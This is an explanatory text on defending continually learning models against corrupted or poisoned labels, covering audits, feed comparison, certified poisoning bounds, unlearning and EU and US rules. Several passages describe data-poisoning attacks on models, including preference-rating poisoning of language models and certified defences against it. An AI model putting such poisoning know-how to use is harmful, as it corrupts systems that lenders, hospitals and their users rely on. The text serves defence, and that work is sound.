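An operator can detect a bad feed with fewer cases by comparing each verified outcome with the feed's label for the same case. If 10% of the feed's labels are wrong, 29 cases give a 95% chance of at least one mismatch. Real records also contain honest mistakes, but about 45 cases are enough to tell a 10% mismatch rate from a normal rate of 2%. The operator still needs the larger sample to measure how far the model's probabilities have moved, because mismatches are only evidence that the feed is wrong.

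The operator should draw the audit sample from its own list of cases, such as all the loans it has made. A sample drawn from the feed's records can never reveal a default that someone withheld. Random sampling can also miss a concentrated attack. In the earlier example, a bribed clerk erased defaults in a group of 200 borrowers out of 10,000. A random audit of 158 borrowers would include about three of them.

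Audit labels can be wrong too. If 5% of them are wrong at random, a real rate of 90% looks like 86%, and the operator needs about 680 cases to tell it from 82%. If the audit has the same 10% error rate as the feed, the real rate also looks like 82%, and no sample is large enough to show a difference. This could happen if the auditor buys a second report from a company that copies the first company's records.

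The audit is so small that an attacker can weaken it by changing a few cases. Of the 158 verified cases, about 142 are events, and changing four of those to non-events cuts the chance of an alarm from 80% to about 40%. The operator can make this harder by choosing cases at random after the feed has reported them and keeping the choice secret.

### Comparing feeds and waiting for labels

Some false reports contradict what the operator already knows, such as a report that the correct answer was missing from a prediction set that contains every possible answer. Most look plausible, but a second feed covering the same cases may disagree with them. If two feeds each make independent errors in 2% of cases, they disagree about 4% of the time. If tampering raises the error rate of one of them to 10%, they disagree about 12% of the time. The operator can detect this increase without verifying any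 outcomes, but can't tell from it which feed got worse.

A third feed can settle that question. Let e₁ be the error rate of feed 1, the same for events and non-events, and let d₁₂ be the share of cases on which feeds 1 and 2 disagree. If all errors are independent:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)

Suppose feed 1 disagrees with each of the others on 11.6% of cases, while feeds 2 and 3 disagree with each other on 3.92%. The formula gives an error rate of 10% for feed 1 and 2% for each of the others.

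The method gives badly wrong estimates if the feeds share a source. Suppose feeds 2 and 3 both copy a register with 10% errors, and feed 1 is independent with 2%. Feeds 2 and 3 always agree, so the formula gives them an error rate of zero and feed 1 a rate of 11.6%. An operator who trusted the result would discard the most accurate feed. Before relying on any comparison, the operator has to trace where each feed gets its records. Paying for several feeds is worthwhile only if they are independent.

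Other labels are wrong because they are assigned too early. If 20% of borrowers eventually default, but only half of those do so within six months, a model that treats every six-month-old loan without a default as repaid will learn a default risk of 10%. Waiting until the outcome is final removes this error. It also gives borrowers time to dispute false records and investigators time to notice tampering before the model learns from it.

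Waiting for labels slows the response to real change. At 100 labels a month, the lender's running average reflects 90% of a change after a little over two months, or after more than 14 months if the lender also waits a year for each label. Survival models reduce this lag by using how long each borrower has gone without defaulting, so recent loans can contribute without counting as repaid. Waiting doesn't help against a false record that nobody ever disputes.

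### Limiting the influence of each source

An operator can also limit how much any one supplier affects the model, for example by using the median of the suppliers' rates instead of pooling their labels. Suppose ten suppliers each send 1,000 labels about similar borrowers. Nine report a default rate of 20%, and the tenth reports no defaults. Pooling the labels gives 18%, but the median is still 20%. The median also limits the effect of honest outliers, so a supplier from a region where 35% of borrowers default would have no more effect than one whose rate was 21%. If anyone can register as a supplier, an attacker can control the median by registering more fake suppliers than there are honest ones.

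The spam filter's impact test rejected harmful messages, but a defence can instead keep suspicious examples and change their labels. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a method that finds the training examples most similar to each one and, if enough of them share a label, gives the example that label. In tests on a simple classifier with 100 training examples, flipping the 20 most damaging labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on tumour data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. Relabelling brought the error rate back close to its original level on all three. The researchers used a separate 100 trusted examples to choose how many similar examples to compare, so the operator needed as much clean data as training data.

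Paudice and colleagues measured classification errors, but their method might also affect predicted probabilities. Suppose similar borrowers have a 20% risk of default, and the operator relabels each one to match the majority of its ten nearest neighbours. In about 97% of cases, at least six of the ten will have repaid. Even without an attack, the method would therefore turn nearly every default into a repayment, and the model would learn a risk of around 3% or less. Relabelling suits tasks where the right answer is almost certain, such as recognising digits, but it can badly distort the probabilities a risk model produces.

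Even correct labels for every example would not stop all attacks. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, did harm with correctly labelled emails. In their study of filters for online learners, Wang and colleagues analysed an attacker who can submit inputs but cannot choose their labels. If there are correctly labelled inputs of every size that push the model straight towards the attacker's target, a simple attack gets it there quickly. In other problems, no number of correctly labelled inputs can move the model to the target.

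### What certified bounds promise

Most defences are backed by evidence that they stopped particular attacks. A certified bound is a proof that no attack within stated limits, even one nobody has thought of yet, can do more than a stated amount of harm.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, obtained such a proof by splitting the data. They divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing software tools into 500 parts and trained a separate copy of a language model on each. The copies vote, as in Scholten and Günnemann's method for prediction sets, and each bad record affects only one copy, so k bad records can't change the result if the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes. If all 500 copies agree, an attacker needs 250 bad records to change the result. For the median test case, the attacker needed at least 249, or 0.5%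 of the data.

A wrong answer can have as strong a certificate as a correct one, and the voting system chose the correct tool in only 67% of cases. It also took 150 seconds per answer on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

The guarantees were weaker for preference training, where the researchers used only 20 copies. Voting could not guarantee any answer against more than nine bad records, while the simulated user in *LLM Hypnosis* submitted at least 250 ratings. With nine bad records, simple voting could guarantee the first token of the answer for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Voting did much better than its guarantee against a real attack that altered 10% of the preferences, cutting the highest success rate from 49% to 6%.

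These certificates cover answers, but splitting the data can also limit errors in probabilities. If the operator averages the probabilities from 500 copies, 25 bad records can move the average by at most 25/500, or five percentage points. But bad records accumulate in a continuous feed. If 1% of 50,000 records are bad, those 500 records are enough to reach every copy. Assigning each supplier to one copy would keep a bad supplier from affecting the other copies, however many records it sent.

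The proof also assumes that the attacker alters a fixed dataset, whereas an attacker on a live feed can adapt as the model changes. For this case, *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the model's average error over the long run. It assumes that each example has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker, who knows everything about the model.

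One can work out a bound for the lender's running average by hand. Suppose an attacker controls a random 5% of the labels in a group with a true risk of 0.9. The attacker does the most harm by recording all of them as non-events, which lowers the long-run average to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Watching the model doesn't help the attacker lower it further, so the stated probability settles at most 4.5 percentage points below the true one. However, an attacker who can choose which 5% of all labels to control could falsify every label in a small group.

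Models with many weights are much harder to analyse. Bose and colleagues studied estimating averages in 20 dimensions, linear classifiers that tell two kinds of image apart, and a linear model that scores chatbot answers. They used the bounds to choose settings that make learning more robust, and the attacks they tried on the image classifiers always did less harm than the bound allowed. They left deep learning to future work. They also assumed that the honest data never change, but operators usually choose online learners because their data do change.

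*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) finds the worst possible attack exactly instead of bounding it from above. It treats training and testing as one optimisation problem, which also covers attackers who adapt during training. The models have a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. In a test with flipped labels, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack within an hour only when there were fewer than six flips. The result also holds only for one starting point and one order of the examples.

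| Work | Attacker | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ghitu and Wicker | Alters a fixed dataset | Language models with 1 to 4 billion weights |
| Bose and colleagues | Adapts during training | Linear models |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Adapts during training | One linear layer, 320 training examples |

Some of these studies provide guarantees for fairly large models and others provide guarantees against adaptive attackers, but none provides both, and none certifies calibration.

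### Cases the model does not influence

Audits and comparisons can show that a label is accurate, but an accurate label may still reflect the model's effect on the outcome. To measure that effect, the operator can keep a random sample of cases outside the model's influence. A lender could approve a few applicants its model would refuse, and a police force could send some patrols to places chosen at random.

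Suppose the lender's model gives a group of refused applicants a 40% risk of default, but the real risk is 30%. The audit formula gives a sample size of 182, so the lender would have to make 182 loans, of which about 55 would default, to find out that the applicants it has been refusing are less risky than its model predicted.

In a hospital, withholding warnings could lead to deaths. A partial substitute is to compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, since their risks are nearly the same but only the first group triggers alerts. This comparison gives little information about patients far from the threshold. It also fails if staff watch the scores and treat patients just below the threshold as if they had triggered an alert.

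Held-back cases don't protect against tampering unless someone verifies their outcomes separately. If their labels come from the same feed as the rest, a clerk can falsify them just as easily.

### Telling tampering from real change

When the frequency of events in the feed drops from 90% to 82%, the operator has to decide whether to let the model update to match. A monitor such as Davis and colleagues' clinical system detects that predictions and recorded outcomes have diverged, but not why. An audit of cases drawn from the operator's own list can distinguish between three explanations.

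| Verified frequency | Feed's records of the audited cases | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | Correct | Real change | Let the model update |
| 90% | Often wrong | Altered or mistaken labels | Stop training and repair the feed |
| 90% | Correct, but many events missing | Selective reporting | Stop training and recover the missing cases |

Without this kind of evidence, both freezing the model and continuing to update it are risky. Freezing protects it from false labels but leaves it out of date if the change is real. The operator can keep the old model in service while training a copy on the new labels, then choose between them when the audit results arrive.

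An audit can't prove intent, because a clerk who misreads a form and one who takes a bribe leave the same false record. The immediate repair is also the same, but a briber may afterwards look for another way to corrupt the feed. Evidence of intent usually comes from other sources, such as access logs or, in the Paris case, well-timed bets.

### Recalibrating, rolling back and unlearning

After the operator stops the corruption, the model still retains what it learned from the corrupted labels. The quickest repair is to recalibrate it on audit labels. In the lender example, the correction reverses the flip-rate formula, giving (stated probability − 0.1) / 0.8, which turns 0.82 back into 0.90.

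Correcting the model takes more data than detecting the corruption did. With 158 verified cases, the estimate of a 90% event rate has a margin of error of almost five percentage points. Reducing this to two points takes about 860 cases. Recalibration also can't separate cases to which the model assigns the same probability. If the model assigns 10% both to ordinary borrowers and to the group whose defaults the clerk erased, any correction will change both groups' probabilities by the same amount.

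A correction can also become outdated. If the model keeps learning from the repaired feed, its prediction will return to 90% by itself, and the formula will then raise that correct 90% to 100%. The operator should either freeze the model while the correction is in place or keep updating the correction.

Rolling back restores a version of the model saved before the corruption began. It works at once, without waiting for training on clean labels to correct the error. It also discards everything the model has learned from correct labels since then, unless the operator has kept those labels and can train on them again. The hardest part is choosing how far back to go. The start of a sudden attack may be obvious, but gradual corruption has no clear beginning, and the most recent saved version may already be affected.

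The practical version of Hu and Duan's defence against infrequent attacks automatically discards the last two updates if their score exceeds a chosen multiple of the recent average. An attacker who increases the poisoning slowly could therefore raise the average along with the score. The full method stores about 3p² numbers in memory for a model with p weights, which is three million for 1,000 weights and three billion billion for a billion weights. An approximation reduces this to a multiple of p.

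Unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular records and keep the rest. For a running average, this is simple arithmetic. Suppose the feed recorded 50 real events in a row as non-events, and 100 correct labels followed. With a weight of 0.01 per label, the estimate is now too low by:

(1 − 0.99⁵⁰) × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.145

Adding 0.145 removes the error exactly. A neural network has no such formula, because each bad label changed the weights used to calculate every later step. Retraining without the bad records is certain to remove their effect. If the operator has split the data among 500 copies of the model, and the bad records are in 25 of them, only 5% of the system needs retraining. Approximate methods need less computation, but the operator then has to check against audit labels that the error is gone.

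All unlearning depends on knowing which records are bad, and deleting false records doesn't bring back true ones that never arrived.

### What official texts require

Three official texts are relevant to these measures: Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the 2025 *AI Data Security* guidance and the US rules on planned changes to medical software. None explicitly requires checking calibration against independently verified outcomes, although the medical software guidance comes close to recommending independent labels.

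Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they go on sale or into use to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, described as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This description fits police forecasts well. It is less clear that it covers a correct hospital warning that misleads the next version of the model because it saved the patient.

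The same article requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It describes the threat as attempts by "unauthorised third parties", so it may be unclear whether it covers a clerk who is authorised to edit the records or a user who is allowed to vote on answers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses how data can shift without an attacker, through feedback loops or changes such as a new X-ray machine. An operator may not know at first whether it is dealing with poisoning or this kind of shift, so in practice it needs to prepare for both.

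According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, developers must also declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics they used. The article doesn't name calibration among those metrics or specify where the test labels should come from, so a lender could in good faith report 82% accuracy measured on its corrupted feed.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives 2 August 2028. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy and technology think tank, also lists an August 2030 deadline that concerns systems for public authorities.

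*AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance from the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners, recommends recording where data came from and using digital signatures and checksums to detect later changes. These measures would expose edits made to a bureau's records on their way to the lender, but not a false record that the bureau itself signed or a correct thermometer reading of air that someone had heated. The guidance also advises operators to check new data before using it, but its main recommendations do not include an audit of calibration.

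A 2022 US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, so that the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA's guidance for AI software recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. It also recommends keeping test data separate from training data and explaining how the manufacturer will determine the correct answers for test cases.

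A hospital can set aside a fifth of its records for testing and still have the same errors in both parts, so separate test data are not necessarily independent. Explaining how the correct answers were established should reveal this problem. Whether anyone checks calibration depends on the performance measures in each plan.
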